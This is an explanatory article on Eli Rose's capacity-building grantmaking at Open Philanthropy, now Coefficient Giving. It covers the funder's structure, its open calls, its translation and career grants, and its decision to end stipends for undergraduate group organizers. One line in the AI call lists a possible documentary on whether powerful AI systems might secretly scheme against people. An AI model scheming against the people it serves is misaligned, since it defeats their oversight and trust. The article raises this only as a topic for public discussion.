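# Eli Rose and Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for global catastrophic risk capacity building

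## Who is Eli Rose, and what does the capacity-building team do?

Eli Rose is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He joined in 2020 and took over its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team in early 2024. The team funds courses, research mentoring, career coaching and similar work so that more people work to prevent global disasters, especially ones caused by advanced AI or pandemics.

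### The funder and its main donor

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

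Program staff, including Rose's team, investigate and recommend grants, but the donors have the final say and usually provide the money. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that the organization does not control Tuna and Moskovitz's money, though the two listen closely to its advice. He added that both had become more involved, so some choices that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' input.

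Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, a change that reflected its growing number of donors. Outsiders tended to equate the organization with Good Ventures, and it wanted other philanthropists to see that they could join. It turned its internal programs into funds that outside donors can support, which also changed the boundaries of Rose's work. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By its own count, it has directed more than $8 billion through more than 6,000 grants since 2014, and it now runs 14 funds.

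### Catastrophic risks, and the people who work on them

A global catastrophic risk is one that could do severe or even irreversible harm to people worldwide. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the Coefficient Giving fund page that lists Rose, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. An older Open Philanthropy description of the team's work referred to larger risks, those that could endanger billions of people. The funder works in this field mainly because few people work on such risks full-time and other philanthropists and institutions give it little money.

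Capacity building means getting more people to work on a problem and improving their skills and connections, rather than paying for the research or policy work itself. One example is MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what would become MATS. According to Coefficient Giving, it was then a side project of some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought a summer program could prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people.

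A direct grant, by contrast, pays for the work itself. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that the funder's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do. A capacity-building grant pays for a course or a fellowship, in the hope that some participants will go on to build such tests, or something nobody has thought of yet. The two sometimes overlap. One of Berger's examples of capacity building is a taskforce at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, whose software engineers gain experience while designing AI evaluations for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

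Asya Bergal, a member of the capacity-building team, describes its remit in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* as roughly to increase the amount of talent working on prevention. In an older description, Open Philanthropy wrote that the team looks for people who "are or could eventually become helpful partners, critics, and grantees," which shows more clearly what the funder gains from the work. A funder with more money than good applicants has an interest in producing more applicants. Berger estimated in 2024 that the number of projects good enough to fund in this area had been growing by around 50% a year. He credited the growth of the community working on these risks, but saw early signs of a slowdown. Although the estimate and explanation are the funder's own, they show why it would keep a whole team for this purpose.

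### Rose's career

Before joining the funder, Rose was director of engineering at Mentor Collective, an educational technology company. His Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Eli Rose*, also lists a degree from Oberlin College, where he studied computer science and creative writing. He arrived in 2020, during a rapid expansion. Grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff working on it only doubled. Berger later attributed this gap to slow hiring.

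By October 2023 Rose was a Senior Program Associate, the title given for him in *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session that six staff members held to advertise more than 20 new jobs. Claire Zabel led the team at the time. She had run it for over five years and had spent the last year looking for a chance to step back.

A few months later, in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, Berger announced that Zabel had decided to step down and that Rose was being promoted to Program Officer and would lead the team "on an interim basis" during a thorough search for a permanent head. The announcement dates from the first seven weeks of 2024, since it refers to July 2023 as "last July" and invites applications for another job until February 18. Zabel stayed at the funder and now leads its preparations for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon.

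It is less clear how Rose's interim post became a lasting one. He later wrote in *Eli Rose*, on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, "I lead the GCR Capacity Building team". In May 2025 Open Philanthropy still gave his title as Program Officer. After Open Philanthropy changed its name, his profile listed him as Program Director, without the word "interim", and described him as leading the team and overseeing its grantmaking.

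A more recent staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Ben Esche*, lists Esche as Interim Program Director of the same team but doesn't state whether Rose has left the post permanently or temporarily. Esche, a chartered accountant who joined in July 2024, had been a Senior Program Associate on the team the year before. It is safe to say that Rose led the team from early 2024 and became Program Director, but it is uncertain whether he still runs it.

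Before 2024, Rose was on the staff but Zabel ran the team, which matters when assigning credit or blame for earlier grants. The program for student group organizers, which the team has since closed, opened during that period, in 2022. The funder's most ridiculed grant for community growth, which helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, also dates from then. Berger, who was co-chief executive when the funder agreed to the grant, took personal responsibility for not objecting. He had failed to foresee that critics would turn an "effective altruist castle" into a symbol of hypocrisy.

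### From "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

Until 2023 the team was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism is the view, common among its members, that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. The word in parentheses presumably distinguished the team from another effective altruism program, on the funder's global health side, that backed charity fundraising groups.

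In *AMA*, the staff explained the name change by saying that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. They chose the new name from a few candidates after a survey and didn't expect it to change their strategy. They also noted that the department's original name, in use as early as 2015, was "global catastrophic risks". Berger, explaining why the wider portfolio was renamed in the same year as this change, similarly said that dangers from AI and pandemics are not only long-term.

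Both answers address the word "longtermism", but neither explains why the team also dropped "effective altruism" from its name. A few months later, Berger said he wanted the funder to have a little more independence from a community and brand that it could not control. That may partly explain it, though he did not connect this with the team's name. Funding for the effective altruism movement continued after the change. Rose has described funding for the movement's own institutions, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, as part of the team's portfolio, and the current fund still lists strengthening the movement among its purposes.

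### Where the team sits, and who else decides

Since the 2025 reorganization, the capacity-building team has recommended grants under at least two funds. Rose appears on the page for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds: academic research and fellowships, community support, and help for people changing careers. But the team's open call for AI projects, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is under a different fund, Navigating Transformative AI. ("Transformative" here means AI that changes civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) Rose and Bergal signed that call as members of the capacity-building team when they posted it on the forum.

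The team has always had other grantmakers besides Rose. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy listed eight staff, one of them an operations coordinator. Bastian Stern has worked with the funder since September 2018, longer than Rose, and is now a Senior Program Officer, according to Coefficient Giving's *Bastian Stern*. Bergal, a former researcher at AI Impacts, joined in April 2021 and is now an Associate Program Officer, according to Coefficient Giving's *Asya Bergal*. Abbey Chaver, a former product manager at several startups, joined in September 2025 and is also an Associate Program Officer, according to Coefficient Giving's *Abbey Chaver*.

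George Rosenfeld, Deputy Director for Global Catastrophic Risks, oversees both capacity building and technical AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*. He works with Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, who is responsible for all of its work on catastrophic risks. Rosenfeld, Oehlsen and the donors are above Rose's team, so the grants in its portfolio aren't necessarily all Rose's personal choice.

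### How much money

The funder has published two totals that look as if they measure the same thing and don't.

| Date | What the total covers | Grants | Amount | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The capacity-building program, under its old heading | 1,270+ | $440+ million | about $350,000 |
| April 2026 | The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund | 250+ | $400+ million | about $1.6 million |

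Both figures are running totals over many years, not annual budgets, and include money granted under Zabel. They can't be added together because they almost certainly count many of the same grants.

The number of grants falls by four-fifths while the total amount barely changes. Since no grants disappeared in those eleven months, the likeliest explanation is that the new fund's count leaves out most of the small awards, such as those to individuals, and perhaps the AI-specific grants that now belong under the other fund. But neither total comes with a rule for what it includes. Berger noted in 2025 that the funder's grants database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, so a total drawn from it would understate what the staff had directed.

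When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away $4 billion across all causes. The 2025 figure is about a tenth of that total. The team is a substantial part of the organization, but not one of its largest.

### What Good Ventures will pay for

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that by default it would enter no new causes in the near term. It stressed that the decision was its own and not the staff's, and that it implied no criticism of the groups losing money. Its stated reason was that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and they had spread themselves too thin.

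This involved little money, but it had a larger effect on staff because it changed what a recommendation has to achieve. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger wrote that his organization would now set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on the donors' limited bandwidth, and that program staff would face more constraints as a result. A grant that looked excellent on its expected results could still be rejected because understanding and defending it would take Moskovitz or Tuna too much effort. Berger gave the example of research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which staff wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund.

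Moskovitz wrote in the comments under Berger's post that nearly every cause takes some of his energy, which he finds harder to spare where he lacks conviction. He said he had deferred to staff for a long time, until there were too many such cases. Critics in the thread wanted a full list of the abandoned areas, which the announcements did not contain, so that other donors could step in. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to build other sources of funding, and argued that this had helped make it dependent on one donor. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear it and agreed that the field needed more funders.

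Donor politics does not necessarily explain every rejection. When a forum user claimed that funding AI Safety Camp, a training program, would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of a leader's public stances, Rose replied that he had evaluated the program himself and that its leadership's involvement in protests against AI companies had played no part in the decision to turn it down. He thought it quite unlikely that protests alone would matter much in decisions about any AI safety talent program.

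Good Ventures has since loosened these restrictions. *An update from Good Ventures*, as updated on October 1, 2025, says that the foundation was again open to work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and some research on the long-run future. When Good Ventures declines a proposal, staff can also seek money for it from other donors. It is hard to tell how much this helps Rose's team, since Berger had said that catastrophic risks was the part of the organization that relied most on a single donor.

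## What does the team pay for, and how does it choose?

The capacity-building team funds training programs, events, discussion groups, media and shared offices. It also pays individuals to study or change careers. Outsiders can learn most about its preferences from its open calls, in which staff describe the work they want and invite anyone to apply. Grantmakers also look for projects themselves. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an overview of the field's donors, Coefficient Giving as a whole usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications.

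### The search for outreach projects

*Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, July 2021) asked for two kinds of work. The first was programs for unusually promising people aged 15 to 25, such as summer camps, scholarships and workshops. The second was podcasts, YouTube channels, books and magazines that would bring effective altruism, longtermism and related ideas to large audiences.

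Their made-up examples were ambitious. One was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for gifted high school students, picked by Olympiad results or test scores. Another offered undergraduates a $20,000 scholarship and a one-week course on effective altruism in Berkeley. A third was a website that would send free books to anyone with a university email address.

The case for starting so young came partly from an Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people whom its advisers thought capable of good work on the long-run future. On average, they first came across effective altruism or similar ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. That's weak evidence for recruiting at 16, because the survey left out everyone who heard the same ideas as a teenager and did nothing with them. Bergal and Zabel knew that some high school outreach projects had reported less success, but gave those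 results little weight because they thought the projects were too loosely targeted. They also warned that programs like these could harm young people by putting them in bad environments.

Rose renewed the call in an Open Philanthropy post on August 17, 2022, and reported figures for the first year. The team had received about 94 applications, roughly 24 of them unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, it funded 25, rejected 28 and passed 15 to two smaller funds. One was still under review, and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. The funded projects received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $200,000 each.

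The program funds over a third of its relevant applicants. Rose wrote that it was limited by the number and quality of applications rather than by money, and that he expected this to continue. He made it easy to apply. A first proposal needed fewer than 750 words, people with only an idea could get up to three months' funding to develop it, and anyone could book a 15-minute video call with him.

The projects he listed included *Asterisk*, a new quarterly magazine; the Apollo Fellowship, a summer program that introduced young competitive debaters to topics such as AI and existential risk; and an essay contest for students who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Rose had picked these to show variety, so they may not be typical. His wish list still included the camps and retreats of 2021, but it now had a separate entry for projects that would bring suitable people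 into AI safety research. When a commenter asked about outreach to mid-career technology workers, Rose said he could imagine good projects of that kind, but that he couldn't tell much from a project's audience about whether he would fund it.

### Paying for translations

Six days later, Rose and Jennifer Waldmann published a narrower call, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (2022). They offered paid work to people who could translate free online material about AI safety, effective altruism and related subjects, or who could hire and supervise professional translators. Their priorities included AI safety course readings, the 80,000 Hours podcast and Robert Miles's videos.

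In their argument, a translator does a smaller version of what the author did. Nate Soares spent some hours writing the essay *On Caring*, which had some effect on its readers. Someone who translates it into French gets a fraction of that effect for less effort, since translating is easier than writing. The translator can also use hindsight to pick the one essay in a hundred that turned out best.

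Rose and Waldmann saw two weaknesses in the case for translations. Someone still has to distribute the translated work, and readers without English would find it harder to get jobs in the field or attend its events. But these readers are also less likely to come across the ideas elsewhere, so a translation that reaches them may make more difference.

Commenters disputed whether bilingual amateurs could do the job. Rose answered that a bilingual person can recognize a bad translation without being able to produce a good one, and that the team needed accuracy more than literary polish. He had some evidence from a Portuguese pilot, in which an intern compared translations by professionals and by bilingual effective altruists without knowing which was which. The best work from each group seemed about equally good, though Rose and Waldmann warned that the sample was small and only one person had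 judged it. A commenter who ran a Russian translation project reported that most readers missed serious errors as long as the text read well, and that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a test. If that holds in other languages, supervisors can't rely only on how well a translation reads.

Another commenter proposed delaying funding for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two and comparing the results. Rose declined because he thought too much would be lost by waiting, and that there were too few languages, with too many other differences between them, to learn anything from the comparison. He expected to learn enough from the details of individual grants. His statistical objection is reasonable, but without a comparison group the team would find it hard to know what would have happened if it hadn't provided the money.

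The team ended the individual grants in November 2023, after making around 40 of them for a total of about $950,000. It cited its own limited capacity and invited proposals from people who would run translation full-time and pay contractors. Open Philanthropy's grant page *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* links to one award on this larger scale, $653,072 to Tlön for translating and distributing material. By April 2025, translation funding had reached about $1,766,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. The named recipients include groups in France, Norway, Germany, Japan and Vietnam, but not Tlön, so its grant may be on top of that total.

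### The two calls of 2024

On August 13, 2024, the team replaced the 2021 call with two new ones. According to the forum's list of posts by Rose, the team posted both from a shared account, so they are better evidence of the team's policy than of Rose's personal opinions.

The first covers AI. The age range of 15 to 25 has gone, and Coefficient Giving now also wants people from academic and professional fields outside computer science. Its categories are broad:

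- **Training and mentorship.** Past grants went to BlueDot Impact's online courses, MATS's programs in Berkeley and ML4Good's in-person AI safety bootcamps around the world. The team had already backed several programs in technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It thought other subjects might be more neglected, such as information security for the most advanced models.
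- **Events.** The team had funded few of these. Its one example is a 2023 workshop in New Orleans hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It especially wanted events that introduce newcomers to experienced professionals, or bring together people who disagree about AI.
- **Groups.** These are regular meetups for a city or a profession, such as a reading group for machine learning engineers in New York. University groups apply separately.
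- **Media and online resources.** The ideas here include a documentary on whether powerful AI systems might secretly scheme against people, with thoughtful cases for and against.
- **Everything else.** This includes career advice, of the kind 80,000 Hours and Successif give, as well as discussion websites, shared offices and event venues.

The call excludes most direct research. An academic lab is unlikely to get general research support, but it could get money for a mentorship program or workshop that it hosts. The exclusion follows from the meaning of capacity building, and it also divides work between teams. Other teams have their own calls, such as the one for AI governance and policy, and staff may pass an application to a team that suits it better. Staff acknowledge that the boundary can be unclear. A $244,728 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to the University of Chicago fits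 the call's scope because it supported a summer fellowship at the university's Existential Risk Laboratory.

The second call, by Rose and Bergal, covers programs and events on effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects, for people at any career stage. They aimed to decide most applications within eight weeks, compared with three months for the AI call, and told applicants that applying to the wrong call was unlikely to affect the outcome. The call was still open in March 2026, when CSDE, a research center at the University of Washington, advertised it in *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

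### Where larger sums have gone

Support for one organization can grow over time, as it did for the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research center that provides space and other support for people and projects in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave LISA £640,000 over two years for a shared office, and £563,600 in July 2024 as general support, which the recipient can spend as it chooses. In March 2025 it added £1,268,000, about $1.65 million.

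Funding for BlueDot Impact has grown faster. Its August 2024 grant was later revised to $2,468,511 over two years, according to *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data. The next grant, announced by Good Ventures, was $25,649,888 over three years, about seven times as much per year.

| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
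| Consultants for Impact | Pilot fellowship for consultants changing careers | June 2024 | $318,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot Impact | General support, mainly for online courses | August 2024 | $2.5 million | Longterm Wiki |
| ARENA | Engineering training for technical AI safety jobs | January 2025 | £845,790 (about $1.0 million) | Longterm Wiki |
| LISA | General support | March 2025 | £1,268,000 (about $1.6 million) | Open Philanthropy |
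| BlueDot Impact | General support over three years | After August 2024 | $25.6 million | Good Ventures |

All five grants belong to the capacity-building area. The funder's biggest known payments for online video are harder to assign because Longterm Wiki, which lists them, doesn't identify the team responsible. They are three grants to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated science videos: $2.6 million in December 2021 for making and translating videos, $3 million in March 2022 for short videos, and $1.7 million in May 2023 for further production. All three predate Rose's time in charge, but they show that the funder was willing to spend millions on reaching a mass audience as well as on small, selective programs.

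Coefficient Giving's grants grew again in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reported commitments of $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical lab, got more than $70 million, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million.

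There isn't enough evidence to credit Rose's team with any of this. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch mostly do direct research, which the team's AI call for proposals doesn't cover, and the grantmakers behind the Redwood and Epoch grants aren't among the team's known staff. A $10 million initial grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute looks more like capacity building, since the institute is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, but the announcement doesn't name the team that made the grant.

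### Money for individuals

People who want to enter the field can also apply for funding without belonging to an organization. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a program for people in any country and at any career stage. The program can pay for a degree, an unpaid internship, a professional certificate or a few months of independent study. The suggested applicants range from a final-year undergraduate who wants a doctorate in machine learning to a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

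Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV and any university transcripts. They also answer a few questions. Staff may consult outside advisers or hold a brief video interview. They aim to decide within six weeks, and can sometimes move faster on request.

The team looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks or the long-term future and have the skills to contribute. A plan may be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, as long as the candidate can explain how the money would help them into a career and how that career would reduce the risks. There is no quota, and staff fund every application they judge to be above the program's general bar. They don't define that bar, so applicants can't calculate their chances in advance.

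The team then considers whether the grant would make a difference. A strong candidate may get nothing if someone else has already offered equivalent support. But a person whose existing funding comes with serious restrictions could still qualify, such as a doctoral student whose stipend requires a lot of teaching or limits the choice of research topic. Recipients must report other income during the grant, and the funder may change the amount or length of its support in response.

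A grant can leave its recipient free to change plans, as Bryce Cai's did. Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. Coefficient Giving awarded Cai three to six months of support for a move into technical AI safety, covering living expenses and a week's visit to Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. Cai planned to work through introductory research projects but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. There Cai built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins. The internship became a full-time job, which Cai still holds.

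Cai estimates that the move would have happened several months later without the grant. That is a real benefit, but smaller than the career story first suggests. Coefficient Giving also chose which four recipients to profile, and all four now work or study in the field, so the profiles can illustrate a good outcome but can't show how often one happens.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, while keeping the final decision. BlueDot had begun making its own small grants that year, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects them to total about $4 million in 2026. The arrangement makes sense for a short-staffed funder, because BlueDot already runs similar grants and meets many possible applicants through its courses. Alexandra Souly, another of the profiled recipients, took a BlueDot course before leaving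 a software job at Microsoft for a funded master's degree, and now tests AI models for the UK government. But the arrangement also means that BlueDot can teach applicants, help assess them and offer them its own grants, while depending on Coefficient Giving for much larger sums. Someone who makes a poor impression on BlueDot may have fewer independent funders to apply to.

### Limited staff, and refusals

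In 2022 Rose was short of good applications. By the spring of 2026 the funder was advertising for more than ten new staff, including some for the capacity-building team, and said its biggest bottleneck was people rather than money (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Each grantmaker in its catastrophic risk teams handles more than $10 million a year on average. The funder has also shortened its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

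This probably favors organizations over individuals. One large grant to BlueDot requires fewer decisions than hundreds of small grants to its students, and the translation program had already closed its individual grants for lack of staff time. It also gives a single investigator's judgment more weight. The funder still expects to turn down many good proposals, but applicants and onlookers often have to guess why.

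One such guess, the "political suicide" theory of why the team turned down AI Safety Camp, came from a former participant who had no grantmaking experience and was trying to imagine how donors saw the camp. Rose rejected the theory and pointed out that the team had made its decision before the post that the critic cited as evidence was published. The critic accepted the correction and linked to it.

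Rose knew the decision first-hand, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's theory. But his broader assurance about training programs covered only protest involvement "on its own", which leaves open whether such involvement could count alongside other concerns. He also did not explain the reasons for the decision. The critic had also suggested more ordinary weaknesses, including a low bar for project leaders and stipends the camp could do without, but Rose neither confirmed nor rejected those.

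## Why did the team stop funding student groups directly?

The team said that student groups need more attention than a large funder gives to small grants, and that paying undergraduates to run them looked odd to other students. In December 2024 Rose announced that effective altruism groups would move to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and that undergraduate stipends would end. In July 2025 the team passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people enter the field, and closed its own program.

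### What the University Organizer Fellowship paid for

Open Philanthropy opened the fellowship in 2022, taking over from a similar CEA program. That August, Bergal and Zabel explained that it paid people to run student groups and covered costs such as food for events. Organizers at any university worldwide could apply, and their groups could focus on effective altruism, AI safety, forecasting, rationality or existential risk. The team did not offer mentoring and referred organizers elsewhere for it.

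Pay was generous by student standards. In an early description of the program, Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates the equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, or about $22 to $38 an hour, reduced in proportion for part-time work. By December 2024, it had lowered the range to $21 to $27 an hour for undergraduates and $25 to $32 for other part-time organizers. The British rates were £15 to £19 and £18 to £23, respectively. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less, so an undergraduate at the later American rates would have earned up to about $400 a week. Full-time organizers in the US started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Groups could also get money for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

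When the fellowship launched, the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated, or 60%. That same month the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller funder that was handing most of its university applicants over to the fellowship, put the fellowship's acceptance rate at about 68%, compared with just under 85% for its own. Both fellowship figures come from the program's first months, so they may not hold for later years.

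By April 2024, fellows at more than 100 universities and cities, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, had received about $5.9 million (Open Philanthropy, 2024). That total is less than a quarter of the three-year grant BlueDot Impact later received.

### Too much work for a large funder

*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced on December 10, 2024, that the team would stop taking applications from effective altruism groups for stipends and group expenses at the end of the month. AI safety groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy.

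Rose wrote that student groups take an unusual amount of energy to fund well, and that the team now had more areas to cover than in 2022. CEA's staff already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so they knew the groups better than a grantmaker who mostly saw applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one. Zabel had worried about this from the start, warning in 2022 that her team had set aside less staff time for student groups than CEA had, and might be slow to make decisions.

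The change also fitted Good Ventures' wish to save its energy, but Rose described the connection as indirect. Good Ventures had not made the decision and was not withdrawing from student groups.

The team's workload is a convincing reason to have someone else run the program, and the team had already ended its individual translation grants for much the same reason. But it isn't a reason to stop paying undergraduates, since CEA could have taken over the stipends along with the groups.

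### The case against paying undergraduates

The team ended stipends for undergraduate organizers of every kind of group, including the AI safety groups it still supported. Rose first announced that the change applied to all student organizers, overlooking the distinction between undergraduates and graduate students. On January 21, 2025, he corrected the post to say that graduate students could still receive stipends if their groups were not focused on effective altruism. He wrote that paying graduate students is less unusual and that they give up more, on average, by spending time on a group.

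Rose's evidence came from surveys of organizers the team had funded. On average, stipends had increased their motivation, hours and self-rated effectiveness. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose called the effect substantive but not enormous. Organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning their pay for fear of how it would look.

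Rose gave no survey numbers, so readers can't tell how many organizers answered, how many extra hours they worked or how many met with disapproval. The evidence also comes from the organizers themselves, who have an obvious reason to speak well of their own pay and can only guess why someone never came back after a first meeting. A survey of students who had heard of a group and stayed away would have been a better test of whether stipends put people off.

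Rose described his thinking in terms of "spending weirdness points wisely", the idea that people will tolerate only so much strangeness, so a group should save it for what matters. Organizers already have to explain unusual ideas about altruism or AI, and he didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well. Undergraduates who run groups in other fields are rarely paid. The team kept funding food and retreats, which can also look unusual on campus, because Rose thought their benefits better justified the downsides.

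This was a change from 2022, when Zabel wrote in her part of Bergal and Zabel's post that the team preferred to explain its unconventional choices rather than drop good ones "out of fear of social censure." She was confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it raised the chance of a very strong group rather than a middling one by five percentage points. She also expected good pay to look more natural in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs. The 2024 decision nevertheless treated undergraduates in both kinds of group alike.

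Zabel had called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years, so the team was free to end it. But Rose didn't report whether better-paid organizers had built stronger groups, which the experiment was meant to test.

### Was it a mistake?

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure argued in a reply to Rose that a funder that makes less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal ends up wasting money. He also thought the change put organizers in an awkward position. They teach students to judge spending by its results, but would now have to explain that the funder stopped paying organizers because people found it weird, even though the results justified paying them. Habryka expected the change to lose more respect in the long run than it saved.

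Zach Stein-Perlman found this circular. He argued that if stipends damage a group's reputation enough, ending them is cost-effective and compromises no principle. Habryka answered that the same defense could justify almost any concession to appearances. The students the team feared alienating were also the ones the clubs hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, so the policy depended on those students not yet understanding it.

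Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had ever been cost-effective. Paid organizers can do more work than volunteers and still not do enough to justify the pay. Their main job is to attract people to altruism, which may be harder when they are paid well for work that volunteers do in almost every other student society. Habryka conceded that he was inferring the funder's view, partly from conversations with staff, who had once rated student groups well above most other grants. But they were rating groups as a whole, and a group can be an excellent investment even if its organizer's stipend adds little.

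Stein-Perlman and David T are right that reputation should count, because student groups exist largely to recruit. But nobody in the exchange could say how many recruits the stipends had driven away, or how many they had brought in through extra work. Without those numbers, neither Habryka's objection nor the replies to it show whether the decision was right.

A commenter named Jason suggested a compromise in which only organizers in financial need would be paid, and no more than students at that university usually earn. Organizers could qualify by receiving need-based financial aid or by giving up a paid campus job. Running a group helps people get competitive jobs in the field, so unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them.

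This proposal fits Rose's evidence better than ending undergraduate stipends altogether. It would still support the organizers who could not have done the work without a stipend, and an ordinary campus wage would be much easier to defend to other students. Rose did not discuss the proposal in his post.

It's unclear how many people it would have helped. Commenting on a parallel announcement by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one organizer wrote that a part-time grant had been the most important thing that made it possible to set up their group, which had no other organizer. Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty. A third thought that was the wrong threshold, since many students who aren't in difficulty still work to pay their living costs. In one British survey, 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs. The team had surveyed its own organizers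 and may have known how many depended on the money, but Rose reported only that "some" did.

### Effective altruism groups under CEA

The Centre for Effective Altruism already paid some groups' expenses and had taken over funding two full-time organizers in the summer of 2024. It now expected to make more grants for snacks, banners and retreats. It allowed set amounts for particular kinds of expense, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups spend more flexibly.

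The Centre for Effective Altruism did not take over the part-time stipends. It thought they could be valuable, but cited its limited staff time and the drawbacks Rose had described, and promised to look into the question in 2025. For the fall 2026 round, its Organizer Support Program still offers mentoring without a stipend, though it asks people to get in touch if this makes them less able to apply. Graduate students who run effective altruism groups therefore lost their stipends too, since Rose's correction covered only other groups.

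The CEA Groups Team and Jemima (2025) warned in *Important announcement for groups* that CEA could not pay out any money in June and July 2025 while it became legally independent. This mostly affected universities whose terms start around then, such as some in Australia and Brazil.

The groups have not collapsed, as some organizers had feared they would. CEA supported more than 100 university groups in the year to June 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that about 700 people completed introductory courses at groups in its main support program in 2025, up from about 650 the year before. At a smaller set of pilot universities with extra support, the number rose from 113 to 235. CEA was also supporting more groups by then, so these totals could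 have risen even if fewer people completed courses at the typical group.

### AI safety groups under Kairos

Kairos began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which tried out mentoring for AI safety groups, found the early results promising and spun the work off into a new organization, founded in mid-2024. Kairos also took over SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $886,285 for Kairos's work with AI safety groups.

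Rose wrote in December 2024 that funding for AI safety groups would stay at Open Philanthropy, but the program closed on July 22, 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. In a post on behalf of the whole team, Open Philanthropy explained that it had wanted to move its small grants elsewhere all along, but had previously seen no clear candidate to take on these groups. It now thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record, and could give organizers more active support. It repeated Rose's assurance that its view of student groups' value had not changed.

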